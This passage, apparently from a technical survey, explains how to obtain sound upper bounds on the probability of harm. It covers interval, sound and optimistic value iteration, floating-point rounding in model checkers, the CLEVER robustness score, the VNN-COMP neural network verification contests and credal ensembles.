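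A smaller tolerance usually helps, but the user can't tell how small it needs to be. *Sound Value Iteration* (Quatmann and Katoen, 2018) gives a small model whose true answer is 0.75. The model checkers PRISM and Storm both returned 0.7248 with a tolerance of 10^−6 and 0.7497 with a tolerance of 10^−8.

### Interval iteration

To fix this, Haddad and Monmege run value iteration twice in parallel. The second run starts with 1 for every state, except those from which harm is impossible, which get 0. After k rounds, its values include every path that has not yet ended safely as if it were harmful, just as BEAVER's upper limit included unresolved branches. The true value always lies between the values from the two runs, and the program stops when they are close enough.

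For the machine, the two runs give 0.083 and 0.917 after 912,000 rounds. They need about 69 million rounds to come within 10^−6 of each other. This is slow, but an analyst who runs out of time can at least see how far apart the two values still are. On the row of 21 states, interval iteration took 10,548 rounds to narrow the answer to between 0.4995 and 0.5005.

Haddad and Monmege also derived an outer bound that requires only the lower run. Let η be the smallest positive probability in the model, and let I be a number of steps within which the process has some chance of finishing from any state under any policy. The probability that the process is still unfinished after n rounds is at most (1 − η^I)^(n/I), with n/I rounded down. Adding this to the lower run's value gives the outer bound. For the machine, I is 1 and η is 10^−7, so after 912,000 rounds the bound is 0.083 + 0.913 = 0.996. The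 second run gives a tighter bound, 0.917, because it uses the actual probability of finishing in each round, which is twice η.

Interval iteration needs some preparation when a policy can keep the process in part of the model forever. Suppose an operator can either wait, which changes nothing, or act, which leads to harm with probability 0.3 and to safety otherwise. The maximum probability of harm is 0.3. In the upper run, however, the waiting state starts at 1, and each round sets it to the larger of its current value and 0.3, so it stays at 1. The lower run reaches 0.3 in one round, and the gap between the two runs never closes.

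Every number from 0.3 to 1 solves the underlying equation, x = max(x, 0.3). The true value is the smallest solution. Value iteration from below approaches it, but the upper run gets stuck at a larger one. Haddad and Monmege remove the extra solutions by merging each group of states in which the process can circulate forever into a single state, keeping only the actions that may lead out of the group. In the example, this removes the option to wait, which does not change the maximum because a policy that waits forever never reaches harm. Without the merging, the upper value would still be sound, but it might stay too high to be useful.

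Baier and colleagues found that the extra work led to mostly modest increases in running time for expected costs, and smaller ones for probabilities, where 1 is already a fairly good upper value to start from.

In probabilistic model checking, "sound" usually means that the reported number is within the tolerance of the true one, above or below. Interval iteration as Quatmann and Katoen describe it returns the midpoint of the interval, which can be slightly below the true maximum. An analyst who needs an upper limit on the probability of harm should use the upper end of the interval.

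### Getting an upper bound sooner

The machine looks the same after every step that does not end the run, and sound value iteration, Quatmann and Katoen's method, uses this kind of repetition. Take first a model with no choice of actions. For each unfinished state, let x be the probability of reaching harm within k steps and y the probability of still being unfinished after k steps. Let u be the highest true probability of harm among the unfinished states. A process that starts in the state with this highest probability either reaches harm within k steps or is then in some unfinished state, where its probability of harm is again at most u. For that state, therefore,

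u ≤ x + y × u, which gives u ≤ x/(1 − y).

Nobody knows in advance which state has the highest probability, so the program takes the largest value of x/(1 − y) over all states as an upper bound and the smallest as a lower bound. The machine has only one unfinished state, and after one round x/(1 − y) is 10^−7/(2 × 10^−7), or exactly 0.5. The two bounds agree, so the method needs one round instead of 69 million. *Sound Value Iteration for Simple Stochastic Games* (2025) extends the method to models where two players have opposing goals. In a similar example in that paper, two-sided iteration takes 682 rounds and sound value iteration takes one. The advantage is smaller on ordinary benchmarks, where Quatmann and Katoen report an average speed-up of about 20%.

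The formula is unsafe when there is a choice of actions, because x and y then describe only the policy that the program is currently following. In one of the paper's examples, the true maximum is 0.5. After two rounds, the program still chooses an action that is worse in the long run, and the formula gives 0.29, which is a bound for that policy only. The algorithm therefore also computes a "decision value", the lowest upper bound for which its current choices would still be best, and never lowers its bound below that. In this example the decision value is 0.75, which keeps the bound sound until the program switches to the better action.

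Hartmanns and Kaminski's more relaxed approach, optimistic value iteration, runs ordinary value iteration until it meets the usual stopping rule, then raises every number slightly. It then runs one more round of updates to test whether the raised numbers are upper bounds. If no number goes up in that round, they all are.

The proof uses the fact that raising some of the inputs to an update never lowers its result. Value iteration from zero starts below the guess, so after any number of rounds its values are still at or below those produced by applying the same updates to the guess. If one round doesn't raise the guess, further rounds don't either. The values from zero therefore never exceed the guess, and neither does their limit, which is the true maximum.

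In their example, the true probability is 0.5 and the tolerance is 0.05. Value iteration stops at 0.42, an error of 0.08. The program guesses an upper bound of 0.47, but an update raises this to 0.476, so the guess fails. The program goes back to value iteration with a smaller tolerance, reaches 0.474 and guesses 0.524. An update lowers this to 0.519 and raises none of the other numbers, which proves that 0.519 is an upper bound.

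The method needs no merging for maximum probabilities, but it may never find a guess that passes. It finished on all 94 benchmark problems that Hartmanns and Kaminski tried, usually taking less than 50% longer than value iteration. It helps much less with the machine, where an update lowers a guess only if the guess is above 0.5. With an absolute tolerance of 10^−6, no guess can therefore pass until the lower value is within 10^−6 of 0.5.

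A list of numbers that passes the test is also a certificate. Someone who distrusts the model checker can do one round of updates on the list in exact fractions and confirm that no number goes up.

### Rounding errors

All these proofs assume exact arithmetic. Computers normally store numbers in 64 bits and round each result to the nearest number they can represent. Hartmanns (2021), in *Correct Probabilistic Model Checking with Floating-Point Arithmetic*, tested the effect of this rounding on a small model where the true probability is 0.5 + 10^−18. He had three tools check the false claim that this probability is at most 0.5.

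| Tool and method | Answer |
|---|---|
| PRISM 4.7, default | Yes |
| PRISM 4.7, interval iteration, tolerance 10^−11 or larger | No |
| PRISM 4.7, interval iteration, tolerance 10^−12 or smaller | Yes |
| PRISM 4.7, exact fractions | No |
| Storm 1.6.4, default | Yes |
| Storm 1.6.4, "sound" option | Yes |
| Storm 1.6.4, exact fractions | No |
| mcsta 3.1, interval iteration | Yes |

PRISM's answer was correct until its precision setting was raised, and then it was wrong. The third tool, mcsta, reported an interval from 0.5 to 0.5, which does not contain the true value. An error of 10^−18 is harmless in itself, but Hartmanns points out that small differences can greatly change the overall result. In some random walks, for example, the long-run behavior depends on whether the probability of moving forward is exactly one half or slightly more.

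Exact fractions avoid the problem but grow longer with every round, so they are practical only for fairly small models. Running value iteration until the stored numbers stop changing doesn't solve it. When mcsta did this on 44 problems in a 2020 competition, nine results were off by more than the specified tolerance.

Hartmanns's solution is directed rounding. Processors can round every result down or every result up, so his version of interval iteration rounds down throughout the lower run and up throughout the upper run. It rounds the model's own probabilities in the same way. One tenth, for example, has no exact binary form, so the lower run uses a number just below it and the upper run a number just above. The interval therefore always contains the true value, but it may stop shrinking before it is as narrow as the user asked. The program then returns the wider interval. On the test model,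 every version with directed rounding returned "unknown", which is correct for an interval with values on both sides of 0.5.

Directed rounding is awkward to program. Java, C# and Python give no control over the rounding direction, so Hartmanns wrote the core in C. He then inspected the compiled code, because a compiler may reuse the result of an earlier identical calculation even though the rounding direction has changed in between. On one Intel laptop, directed rounding roughly doubled the running time with older processor instructions, but hardly changed it with newer ones that specify the direction for each operation.

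Hartmanns noted that nobody could prove such a program correct with ordinary rounding, because the program is incorrect. Directed rounding made a proof possible, and *A Formally Verified IEEE 754 Floating-Point Implementation of Interval Iteration for MDPs* (2025) provides one. The proof assistant Isabelle/HOL checked the proofs, which cover both the preparation of the model and the iteration. The paper also simplifies the definitions used in that preparation and gives a more precise proof of an earlier proposition.

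### What the tools do by default

Sound methods have been available for years, but users have often had to select them. Quatmann and Katoen wrote in 2018 that PRISM and Storm used value iteration by default. A year later, Hartmanns and Kaminski said that several model checkers still defaulted to unsound value iteration because the alternatives took effort to implement, and that optimistic value iteration left "no more excuse". In October 2021, PRISM 4.7 still used an unsound algorithm by default, and Storm 1.6.4 had a separate option for sound methods.

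Defaults change between versions, so anyone who relies on a reported maximum should find out which algorithm produced it. A result from plain value iteration is an inner estimate, however small the tolerance. The user should also compare the threshold with the whole interval. If the threshold falls inside the interval, the only justified answer is "unknown", but Hartmanns found that none of the three tools appeared to check for this.

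*Probabilistic Model Checking Taken by Storm* (Volk, Heck and colleagues, 2026) shows how to use Storm on interval Markov decision processes, which generalize ordinary ones by letting each transition probability lie anywhere in a range. The upper probability of harm is then the maximum over these ranges as well as over policies.

### Sampling policies

All the iterative methods store at least one number for each state, and some models have too many states for that. Scheduler sampling needs very little memory. The program draws a random integer to represent a policy. Whenever a simulation reaches a state, the program selects the action by applying a hash function, a fixed formula with random-looking output, to the state and the integer. The same integer always gives the same action in the same state, so the program doesn't need to store the policy. It simulates many policies and reports the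 highest estimated probability of harm.

Developers of scheduler sampling describe its result as an underestimate of the maximum, because the worst policy may not be in the sample. When PRISM reported that value iteration had converged, it gave no such warning, although its result was also too low.

The underestimate can be large. Suppose harm is likely only if a policy makes the wrong choice in each of 20 particular states, with two actions in each. A random policy does this with probability 2^−20, about one in a million, so a sample of 1,000 policies has a 99.9% chance of including no such policy. Some versions simulate every sampled policy briefly, discard the less harmful half, and use the remaining simulations on the rest. This makes better use of the simulations but cannot find policies outside the sample.

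Simulation noise has the opposite effect and can push the highest estimate above the true maximum, as in two-level Monte Carlo. Here too, new simulations of the selected policy can give a valid lower limit on the upper probability, but not an upper limit.

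## Robustness scores estimated from sampled gradients

An image classifier can change its answer when someone alters an image too slightly for a person to notice. Researchers call the altered image an adversarial example. A classifier is robust at an image if no alteration up to a given size changes its answer.

Robustness can be stated as the upper probability of error over the credal set of all distributions on inputs within a distance ε of a correctly classified image. This upper probability is 0 if the network classifies all of these inputs correctly and 1 if it misclassifies even one, because the set includes the distribution that puts all its probability on that input.

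As ε grows, the upper probability jumps from 0 to 1 at the distance of the nearest misclassified input. An attack, which searches for adversarial examples, can give an upper bound on this distance, but a safety guarantee needs a lower bound. Overestimating the distance is therefore dangerous, because it can imply an upper probability of 0 where the true one is 1.

### The CLEVER score

A classifier gives each class a number and picks the class with the highest. The margin is the chosen class's number minus a rival class's number. If the margin is 2 and changes by at most 10 per unit of distance, the rival's number cannot exceed the chosen class's at any distance below 2/10 = 0.2. The 10 is a Lipschitz constant, like the one used earlier to get an outer bound from a covering. Mistaking the constant for 4 would make the safe distance appear to be 0.5.

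For a smooth network, the constant is the length of the longest gradient in a ball around the image. A gradient's length measures how steeply the margin changes at a point. One gradient is quick to compute, but finding the longest is a hard maximization problem. Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, proposed a score called CLEVER that estimates this maximum length from samples. With the settings in their experiments, the procedure is as follows.

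1. Draw 1,024 points uniformly from a ball of radius 5 around the image and record the length of the longest gradient among them.
2. Do this 500 times, which gives 500 batch maxima.
3. Fit a reverse Weibull distribution to the 500 maxima.
4. Use the endpoint of the fitted distribution as the Lipschitz constant.
5. Divide the margin by this constant, and report 5 if the result is higher than 5.

For a score that covers all rival classes, the program repeats this for each one and keeps the smallest result.

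Under the reverse Weibull distribution, a batch maximum has probability exp(−[(a − y)/b]^c) of being at most y, for y below the endpoint a, and zero probability of exceeding a. Weng and colleagues fit a, b and c by maximum likelihood. They extrapolate because, as they acknowledge, nobody knows how close the longest sampled gradient is to the true maximum. The fitted endpoint is always above the longest sampled gradient, so the extrapolation makes the score more cautious, though it may still not be cautious enough.

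### Why the samples cannot confirm the fit

The extrapolation relies on the Fisher–Tippett–Gnedenko theorem, which states that if the suitably rescaled maxima of increasingly large batches converge to a limiting distribution, that distribution belongs to one of three families. Only the reverse Weibull family has a finite upper endpoint, so CLEVER depends on the limit existing and being reverse Weibull. It also depends on batches of 1,024 being close to the limit, so that the unsampled gradients follow the same pattern as the sampled ones.

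Weng and colleagues argue that the limit must have a finite endpoint because the gradients are bounded. This doesn't follow, since the maxima of some bounded quantities converge to the Gumbel family, which has no endpoint. A second problem is that networks with the common ReLU activation, which replaces negative numbers with zero, are linear on each of finitely many pieces, so their gradients take only finitely many values. The maximum of a large enough batch is then almost certain to equal the largest of these values, so it has no limiting distribution of the kind the theorem describes. The fit might still be a good approximation if there are many pieces, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it.

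To check the fit, Weng and colleagues ran a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which compares the observed maxima with the fitted curve. For nearly all images, the test did not reject the reverse Weibull distribution at the 5% level. But the test uses only the sampled gradients. Suppose very steep gradients occur in a region that fills one billionth of the ball. All 512,000 samples miss this region with probability 0.9995, and the fit then looks as good as it would without the region. The sample-size theorem for random search limits the share of the ball where gradients are steeper than the sampled maximum, but not how steep they are.

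Almost all the samples also come from near the surface of the ball, because an ImageNet photograph has 150,528 numbers and a ball with that many dimensions has almost all its volume there. In a ball of radius 5, more than 99% of uniform samples are over 4.999 away from the image. The two attacks that Weng and colleagues ran on ImageNet networks succeeded at average distances between 0.19 and 2.41, where the program would practically never draw a sample.

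The paper's own results include scores that are too high. The table compares the average score with the average Euclidean distance at which the Carlini–Wagner attack succeeded on the same images. The rival class is always the one the network ranks second.

| Network | Attack succeeded at | CLEVER score |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, fully connected | 1.128 | 1.383 |
| MNIST, convolutional with bounded ReLU | 1.404 | 1.583 |
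| CIFAR-10, fully connected | 0.262 | 0.599 |
| CIFAR-10, convolutional | 0.188 | 0.123 |
| ImageNet, Inception-v3 | 0.287 | 0.234 |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 0.212 | 0.134 |

In the first three rows, the average score is above the average distance of a successful attack, so at least some individual scores must exceed the true safe distance. Some scores can exceed it even when the average is below the attack distance. For Inception-v3, the score was above the attack distance for 15% of images with this rival, and for 25% when the rival was the class the network ranked least likely. Weng and colleagues note that the excess was fairly small in these cases. The other two ImageNet networks had such errors on at most 4% of images. The true error rates could be higher, because a better attack might have succeeded at shorter distances.

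### Goodfellow's objection and the reply

*Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size* (Goodfellow, 2018) describes a network on which the score fails completely. The network first rounds every pixel up to a multiple of 1/255. This hardly changes what it computes, but makes its output a step function of the original pixels. The gradient is zero everywhere except at the jumps, and a random sample has no chance of landing exactly on a jump. CLEVER therefore gives the network the highest possible score, as if its output were constant.

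A staircase function has no Lipschitz constant, which CLEVER requires, so Goodfellow replaced each jump with a narrow, steep ramp that gives it one. If the ramps take up one part in 10^12 of each pixel's range, there is about a 93% chance that all 512,000 samples taken around an ImageNet photograph land on flat steps. In that case the sampled constant is zero, which gives a score of 5. The true Lipschitz constant is enormous, and dividing the margin by it would give a safe distance close to zero, which is sound but useless.

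Goodfellow summarized his criticism of CLEVER as "an estimate of a bound is not a bound". He also pointed out that a computer rounds every number, so any function it computes is either constant or changes in jumps. In practice, rounding can turn very small gradients into zeros, and a user who gets a good CLEVER score can't tell whether the network is robust or the gradients were uninformative.

In *On Extensions of CLEVER* (2018), Weng, Zhang and colleagues replied that the score is meant for designers who know how their network processes its input. Such a designer can compute gradients as if the rounding step were not there, since rounding leaves an image almost unchanged. They also said that CLEVER avoids one common source of vanishing gradients because it uses the class scores before the network converts them to probabilities. They added that sampling many points helps CLEVER reach points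 outside small flat regions.

Weng and colleagues tested this on a 121-layer network with two input transformations that hide gradients. For the second-choice class, the average score was 0.142 without a transformation, 0.102 when they reduced each color channel from 8 bits to 3, and 0.115 with JPEG compression. The transformations did not inflate the scores, and they concluded that they had resolved Goodfellow's concerns.

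That seems right only for transformations the user knows about. Goodfellow had already said that CLEVER might give reasonable estimates if users knew what was hiding the gradients and removed it. The reply includes no way to detect a cause that nobody has noticed, and the score is still an estimate from samples.

The same paper introduces a second-order score, which uses the gradient at the image and a sampled maximum of the curvature around it. On one CIFAR-10 network, the new score was higher than the old one for 82% of images when the rival class was the network's second choice. Weng and colleagues treat higher scores as improvements as long as they stay below the attack distance. But the attack distance is an upper limit on the safe distance, so a score below it can still exceed the safe distance.

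### Bounds carried through every layer

A program can avoid sampling by computing, for every layer, a range that contains all the values its units can take. Suppose x is an input between −1 and 1, and the margin is

1.5 − ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x).

This equals 1.5 − |x|, so its true minimum is 0.5 and the classification is robust. Interval propagation bounds each ReLU term between 0 and 1, so its lower bound on the margin is 1.5 − 1 − 1 = −0.5. This bound is sound but too loose to prove robustness, because it allows both terms to equal 1 at once, which is impossible for any single x.

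Linear bound propagation tracks how each unit depends on the input. For x between −1 and 1, ReLU(x) is at most (x + 1)/2 and ReLU(−x) is at most (1 − x)/2. These bounds add up to 1 for every x, so the margin is at least 0.5. Splitting the input range at 0 and using plain intervals on each half gives the same result. When x is at least 0, ReLU(−x) is 0 and ReLU(x) is at most 1, and the other half is symmetric.

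Modern verifiers combine linear bounds with such splitting, in a version of the branch and bound used for credal networks. If a verifier stops early, some branches remain unproved and it returns "unknown". A crude calculation loosens the bounds but leaves them valid, whereas a poor sample of gradients makes the CLEVER score too high.

Tools of this kind again performed best in the field's annual contest, according to *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026). The winner, α,β-CROWN, solved 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track.

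### Hidden counterexamples

A sound method can still give false results if the program that implements it has a bug. Such bugs are hard to notice when one verifier reports a proof and no other program finds a counterexample. In the 2023 contest, the verifier Marabou reported proofs for an entire benchmark of vision transformers, a type of image network. The organizers later found that these results were unsound because of problems with an external solver.

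Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024) built *SoundnessBench*, a set of test problems with known answers. They trained 26 small networks to misclassify chosen points near certain inputs while classifying other nearby points correctly. They then ran strong attacks, including one with 1,000 random starts of 5,000 steps each, and kept only the 206 problems where every attack missed the hidden counterexample. For each of these problems, the upper probability of error estimated from the attacks would be 0, but the true value is 1.

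Three established verifiers reported false proofs for some of these problems. On two networks with average pooling, a layer that averages small windows of its input, α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT both falsely reported robustness for all ten problems when they split on the network's units. Both tools computed bounds with the same library, which assumed that the window always moves by its own width. That assumption was false for these networks, and the developers have since fixed the error. The 2023 version of Marabou gave false proofs for 29 of 30 problems on three other networks, and the cause remains unknown.

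Until then, the contest had mostly relied on comparing tools with each other. But two verifiers can agree because they contain the same mistake, as the shared library shows. PyRAT and the 2024 version of Marabou gave no false proofs on the problems they could handle.

### What a counterexample can settle

A search from below can refute a claimed proof of robustness by finding a single misclassified input within the allowed distance, and anyone can check that input by running the network once. Most verifiers therefore start with an attack and try to prove robustness only if the attack fails.

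The contest also depends on such searches. In 2026, a correct answer earned 10 points, a wrong one lost 150, and "unknown" scored zero. If two tools disagreed, the one reporting a violation had to supply a valid counterexample. A false proof was therefore penalized only if another tool found a counterexample or the organizers knew the answer. The penalty also doesn't require complete soundness, because a tool that is right more than 93.75% of the time gains points on average by guessing.

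One entry, SobolBox, samples inputs, improves the most promising ones by local optimization, and reports a proof if the range of outputs it found contains no violation. Its developer describes these results as "high-confidence but unsound". SobolBox tied for first place on two benchmarks without an error. On a third, which tests networks that generate images, it received two penalties and finished with −110 points. The organizers still credited it with nine proofs on that benchmark, where no other tool had more than eight.

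The vision transformers from 2023 were also in the 2026 contest. The tool ACT reported proofs for all 200 problems and received full marks, while α,β-CROWN proved 123. No tool found a counterexample. ACT's proofs may all be correct, but the contest could not confirm them.

SoundnessBench has been part of recent contests. In 2025, every problem in it had a counterexample, so *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025) warned that any reported proof probably came from a bug. The 2026 version mixed in problems without counterexamples. Of its 60 problems, α,β-CROWN found counterexamples to 45, PyRAT to seven and CORA to none. If CORA had treated a failed search as a proof, it would have been wrong at least 45 times. Instead it proved 14 problems and received no penalty. (The team behind α,β-CROWN proposed the benchmark, which may have helped its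 tool.)

The error total in the 2026 report is a poor measure of false proofs because it includes missing and invalid counterexamples. The tool Agate had 955 errors, and its developer blamed many on a late bug that corrupted its counterexamples. Vibecheck, which its developers wrote in two months with the AI system Claude Code, finished second with no recorded errors.

Even counterexamples need careful checking. Earlier contests accepted inputs that violated the stated limits by a small tolerance, so one tool could find a "counterexample" just outside the allowed region while another correctly proved that none existed inside it. The 2026 rules required the input to satisfy the limits exactly. If the output met the conditions for a violation only to within 0.0001, the tool still earned its points, but the organizers did not use the result against other tools. Ladner and colleagues say that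 a longer-term goal is to require verifiers to supply proofs of robustness that others can check. Checking these certificates would expose false claims of robustness even when nobody had found a counterexample.

### Rounding in the deployed network

Even a verifier without bugs may analyze a different network from the one deployed. Most verifiers prove facts about a network that computes with exact real numbers, but the deployed network rounds after every operation, so the result of a sum can depend on the order of its terms.

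For example, in 32-bit arithmetic, computing 16,777,216 + 1 − 16,777,216 from left to right gives 0, because the first addition rounds back to 16,777,216. Subtracting the two large numbers first gives 1. A verifier that uses the second order gets an interval from 1 to 1, which is correct for exact arithmetic but does not contain the 0 that the deployed network may compute. Directed rounding doesn't help, because the verifier's order involves no rounding.

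In *No Soundness in the Real World*, Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) call a verifier practically sound if its bounds contain every output that the deployed network can produce. They proved that interval propagation is practically sound if the deployment's order of operations and precision are fixed and the verifier uses the same ones. If the order can vary, as it often does with the hardware, software or number of images processed together, the intervals may miss possible outputs. Using networks designed to exploit such differences, they obtained false guarantees from all eight verifiers they tested.

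The danger seems much smaller for ordinary networks. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (Murray, 2026) tested a formally verified program that certifies an image if its margin exceeds the Lipschitz constant times the distance ε. On three normally trained networks, a search found false certificates only at distances between about 4 × 10^−8 and 2 × 10^−6. At the standard distances, from 0.141 to 0.3, an incomplete search found none among the test images.

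Murray then constructed a check that certifies an image only if the margin exceeds the Lipschitz constant times ε plus a bound on the rounding errors over the whole ball. Goodfellow had pointed out that a network on a computer has no Lipschitz constant. The check deals with this by using the constant of the exact network and accounting for rounding separately.

The constant is calculated from the most that each weight matrix can stretch a vector. A common method, power iteration, approaches this maximum from below, so stopping early would underestimate it and make the safe distance too large, as in CLEVER. Murray uses Gram iteration, which approaches the maximum from above, and also tracks its rounding error. The resulting constant covers all inputs and is often larger than necessary near a particular image, so the check may reject images that are robust.

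The stricter check takes milliseconds per image and certifies almost as many correctly classified images as before, except on the CIFAR-10 network. The proof assistant Rocq checked the theory, given some standard facts about matrix norms. Nobody has formally verified the Python program that issues the certificates, so it could still contain a mistake like the one in the average-pooling code.

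## Neural network ensembles treated as credal sets

The verifiers in the previous section analyzed one network over many inputs. Networks trained on the same data from different random starting points can give different outputs for the same input, so uncertainty remains even for a single input. A deep ensemble consists of several such networks. A Bayesian neural network instead has a probability distribution over its weights, called the posterior, and each draw from the posterior gives an ordinary network.

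Users of both methods normally average the predictions, which hides how much the predictions differ. Wang, Cuzzolin and colleagues (2025), in *Credal Wrapper of Model Averaging for Uncertainty Estimation in Classification*, turn the predictions into a credal set. They call the method a wrapper because it works on networks that are already trained.

### From five predictions to a credal set

Suppose five networks in a driverless vehicle look at the same camera image and estimate what is ahead.

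| Network | Clear road | Debris | Pedestrian | Cyclist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.06 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| 2 | 0.92 | 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| 3 | 0.91 | 0.04 | 0.02 | 0.03 |
| 4 | 0.93 | 0.04 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| 5 | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.04 |

For each class, the wrapper records the lowest and highest probabilities, so the interval for a pedestrian runs from 0.01 to 0.03. The credal set contains every distribution over the four classes that assigns each class a probability within its interval.

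A classifier still has to give one answer, so Wang and colleagues use the intersection probability. This places each class's probability the same fraction of the way from its lower limit to its upper limit, using the fraction that makes the probabilities sum to one. Here the lower limits sum to 0.96 and the upper limits to 1.06, so the fraction is 0.04/0.10 = 0.4, and the probability of a pedestrian is 0.01 + 0.4 × 0.02 = 0.018.

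Most of their experiments use five networks or five draws from a posterior. They note that most papers use no more than five, because each extra network takes memory and computing time.

### Two meanings of the highest prediction

The highest probability of a pedestrian in the table is 0.03. If the credal set consists of the five networks' predictions and their mixtures, this is the exact upper probability, because the analyst has evaluated every network that defines the set.

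The analyst may instead care about every network that fits the training data about as well as these five. For that larger set, 0.03 is only an inner estimate of the upper probability of a pedestrian. If a sixth such network gives the four classes probabilities of 0.86, 0.03, 0.07 and 0.04, the upper probability is at least 0.07, so 0.03 is too low by at least 0.04.

A small change of wording can make a sampled maximum look like an upper bound. Suppose an engineer correctly writes that the highest pedestrian probability among the five networks is 0.03. In a safety report, this becomes "the worst-case probability of a pedestrian is 0.03", and a reviewer whose limit is 0.05 approves the system. The reviewer thinks the number covers every plausible network, but a sixth plausible network gives a probability above 0.05.

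Five networks are also a very small sample. If they differ only in their random starting points, a sixth network trained in the same way has a one-in-six chance of giving a higher value than all of them, ignoring ties. By the sample-size formula for random search, five training runs show with 95% confidence only that at most about 45% of all such runs would give a higher value than the highest of the five.

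### Events made of several classes

Harm might mean hitting a pedestrian or a cyclist. The five networks give this event probabilities of 0.04, 0.03, 0.05, 0.03 and 0.05, so the upper probability over their mixtures is 0.05.

The wrapper's set gives a higher value. The upper limits for the two classes sum to 0.07, but clear road and debris have a combined probability of at least 0.94, so the two classes can have at most 0.06. The distribution (0.90, 0.04, 0.02, 0.04) reaches this value and satisfies all four intervals, although no mixture of the five predictions produces it.

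The wrapper's set and the mixtures give the same upper probability for any single class, because one of the networks assigns the highest probability that the interval allows. They also give the same upper probability that a given class does not occur. With three classes, every event that is neither certain nor impossible is one of these two kinds, so the upper probabilities can differ only when there are four or more classes.

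The 0.06 is therefore an outer bound for mixtures of the five networks, 0.01 above the highest probability any mixture gives. It is not an outer bound for all networks that fit the data, since the sixth gives a pedestrian or cyclist a probability of 0.11. Wang and colleagues correctly describe their intervals as more conservative than the mixtures, but the intervals never raise the limit for a single class.

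They also prefer intervals because describing the set of mixtures in full can require a calculation for every possible event, and C classes give 2^C events. An analyst who cares about one harmful event can avoid this computation by adding up the probabilities each network gives to the harmful classes and taking the largest of the five sums.

### How well the wrapper estimates uncertainty

Wang and colleagues offer the wrapper as a way to estimate uncertainty and do not claim that it bounds the probability of harm. It does well as an estimator. Their main test mixes familiar images with images from a different collection and checks whether the unfamiliar ones receive higher uncertainty scores. Each score is the difference between the highest and lowest entropy in the credal set, where entropy measures how evenly a distribution spreads its probability.

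Each pair has one familiar and one unfamiliar image, and the table gives the percentage of pairs in which the unfamiliar image gets the higher score. Guessing would give 50%. Each ensemble has five networks, and the results are averages over 15 runs.

| Training images | Unfamiliar images | Ordinary ensemble | Credal wrapper |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | House numbers (SVHN) | 89.6 | 93.8 |
| CIFAR-10 | Tiny-ImageNet | 86.9 | 88.8 |
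| CIFAR-100 | House numbers (SVHN) | 73.8 | 80.2 |
| CIFAR-100 | Tiny-ImageNet | 78.8 | 81.0 |
| ImageNet | ImageNet-O | 65.7 | 66.2 |

In a separate test with CIFAR-10 and house numbers, the wrapper scored 93.5 with five networks and 95.8 with 25, while an ordinary ensemble of 25 scored 91.3.

They also measured calibration error, the average gap between a classifier's confidence and its accuracy. For one type of ensemble, the intersection probability reduced the error on corrupted images from 0.314 to 0.200, but raised it on clean images from 0.015 to 0.033.

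Computing the uncertainty score requires searching the credal set for its highest and lowest entropy. Finding the highest is a convex problem, which a standard solver handles well. The lowest is at an extreme point of the set, and a local solver can stop at the wrong one, returning too high a minimum and therefore underestimating the uncertainty. When there are many classes, Wang and colleagues save time by merging the less likely ones, but they found that merging too many also leads to underestimates.

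Adding networks to an ensemble can widen its intervals but never narrow them. For a Bayesian network whose draws can land anywhere in the space of predictions, Wang and colleagues point out that the set eventually grows to include every distribution. The upper probability of any harmful class then approaches 1. The limit after five draws is therefore not an approximation to some useful limit that more draws would reveal. To define a useful one, the analyst needs a rule that excludes implausible networks. (One such rule keeps only the candidates whose posterior probability is at least a set fraction of the highest.)

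### Networks that fit nearly as well as the best

In *Credal Prediction based on Relative Likelihood*, Löhr, Hofman and colleagues (2025) give an explicit rule for which models to include. They include every model whose likelihood, the probability it gives to the observed data, is at least α times that of the best model, for some α between 0 and 1.

For a coin, this set is easy to compute. Suppose a fair coin lands heads six times in ten tosses. The best-fitting probability of tails is 0.4, and with α = 0.9 the set runs from 0.331 to 0.472. The upper probability of tails is therefore 0.472, below the true value of 0.5. Even a search that finds the exact maximum over the set can give too low a bound if the set excludes the true value. Lowering α to 0.8 would widen the set enough to include 0.5.

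For neural networks, nobody can compute the ends of the interval, so an analyst has to search for members of the set. Löhr and colleagues explain that ordinary training is a poor way to search, because it drives every network toward the best fit and the ensemble clusters there. Repeating the training doesn't solve this. Their method starts each network nearly certain of one class, rotating through the classes, and stops training early, at a different likelihood for each network. This spreads the predictions out, but the result is still an inner estimate. They leave open how many networks an accurate approximation needs.

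They tested coverage, which is how often the credal set contains the true distribution of labels. They estimated the true distributions from human annotations, with 100 people labeling each example in one dataset. Coverage is more relevant to a safety limit than the ability to detect unfamiliar images. Lowering α tends to increase coverage, but in their house-number test it reduced the detection score from 94.8% at α = 1 to 90.6% at 0.8 and 58.2% at 0.2. A method can therefore score well on detection with sets that are too small to contain the true distribution.

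Löhr, Hofman and colleagues (2026), in *Credal Machine Learning for Risk-Averse Decision Making*, found another sign that ensemble-based sets can be too small. As they corrupted images of blood cells more severely, the existing credal methods they compared became much less accurate, but the credal sets hardly grew.

Löhr and colleagues' own method uses a simpler set, which makes the maximization easy. It treats the class probabilities for one input as unknown, like the probability of tails, and counts training examples as evidence according to how similar they are to the input. If the similar examples count as ten observations, six of the first class and four of the second, the upper probability of the second class is 0.472, as for the coin. If they count as only two observations in the same proportion, it rises to 0.56. These are exact maxima, but they depend on how the network represents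 similarity. Löhr and colleagues say that this dependence needs closer study and that formal guarantees for their sets remain an open question.

### Statistical verification with three networks

*Distributionally Robust Statistical Verification with Imprecise Neural Networks* (Dutta, Caprio and colleagues, 2023) aims for a guarantee about control systems. Three small networks learn to predict a simulated robot's performance score from its starting state, and their highest and lowest predictions serve as upper and lower limits.

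Their training method distinguishes this approach from a plain maximum over three networks. The loss penalizes the squared distance by which scores fall outside the limits, and adds β times the distance between the limits. After training, they widen the limits by λβ on each side. According to their theorem, a score falls within the widened limits with probability at least 1 − 1/λ, averaged over starting states. In the experiments, λ is 20, so the target is 95%.

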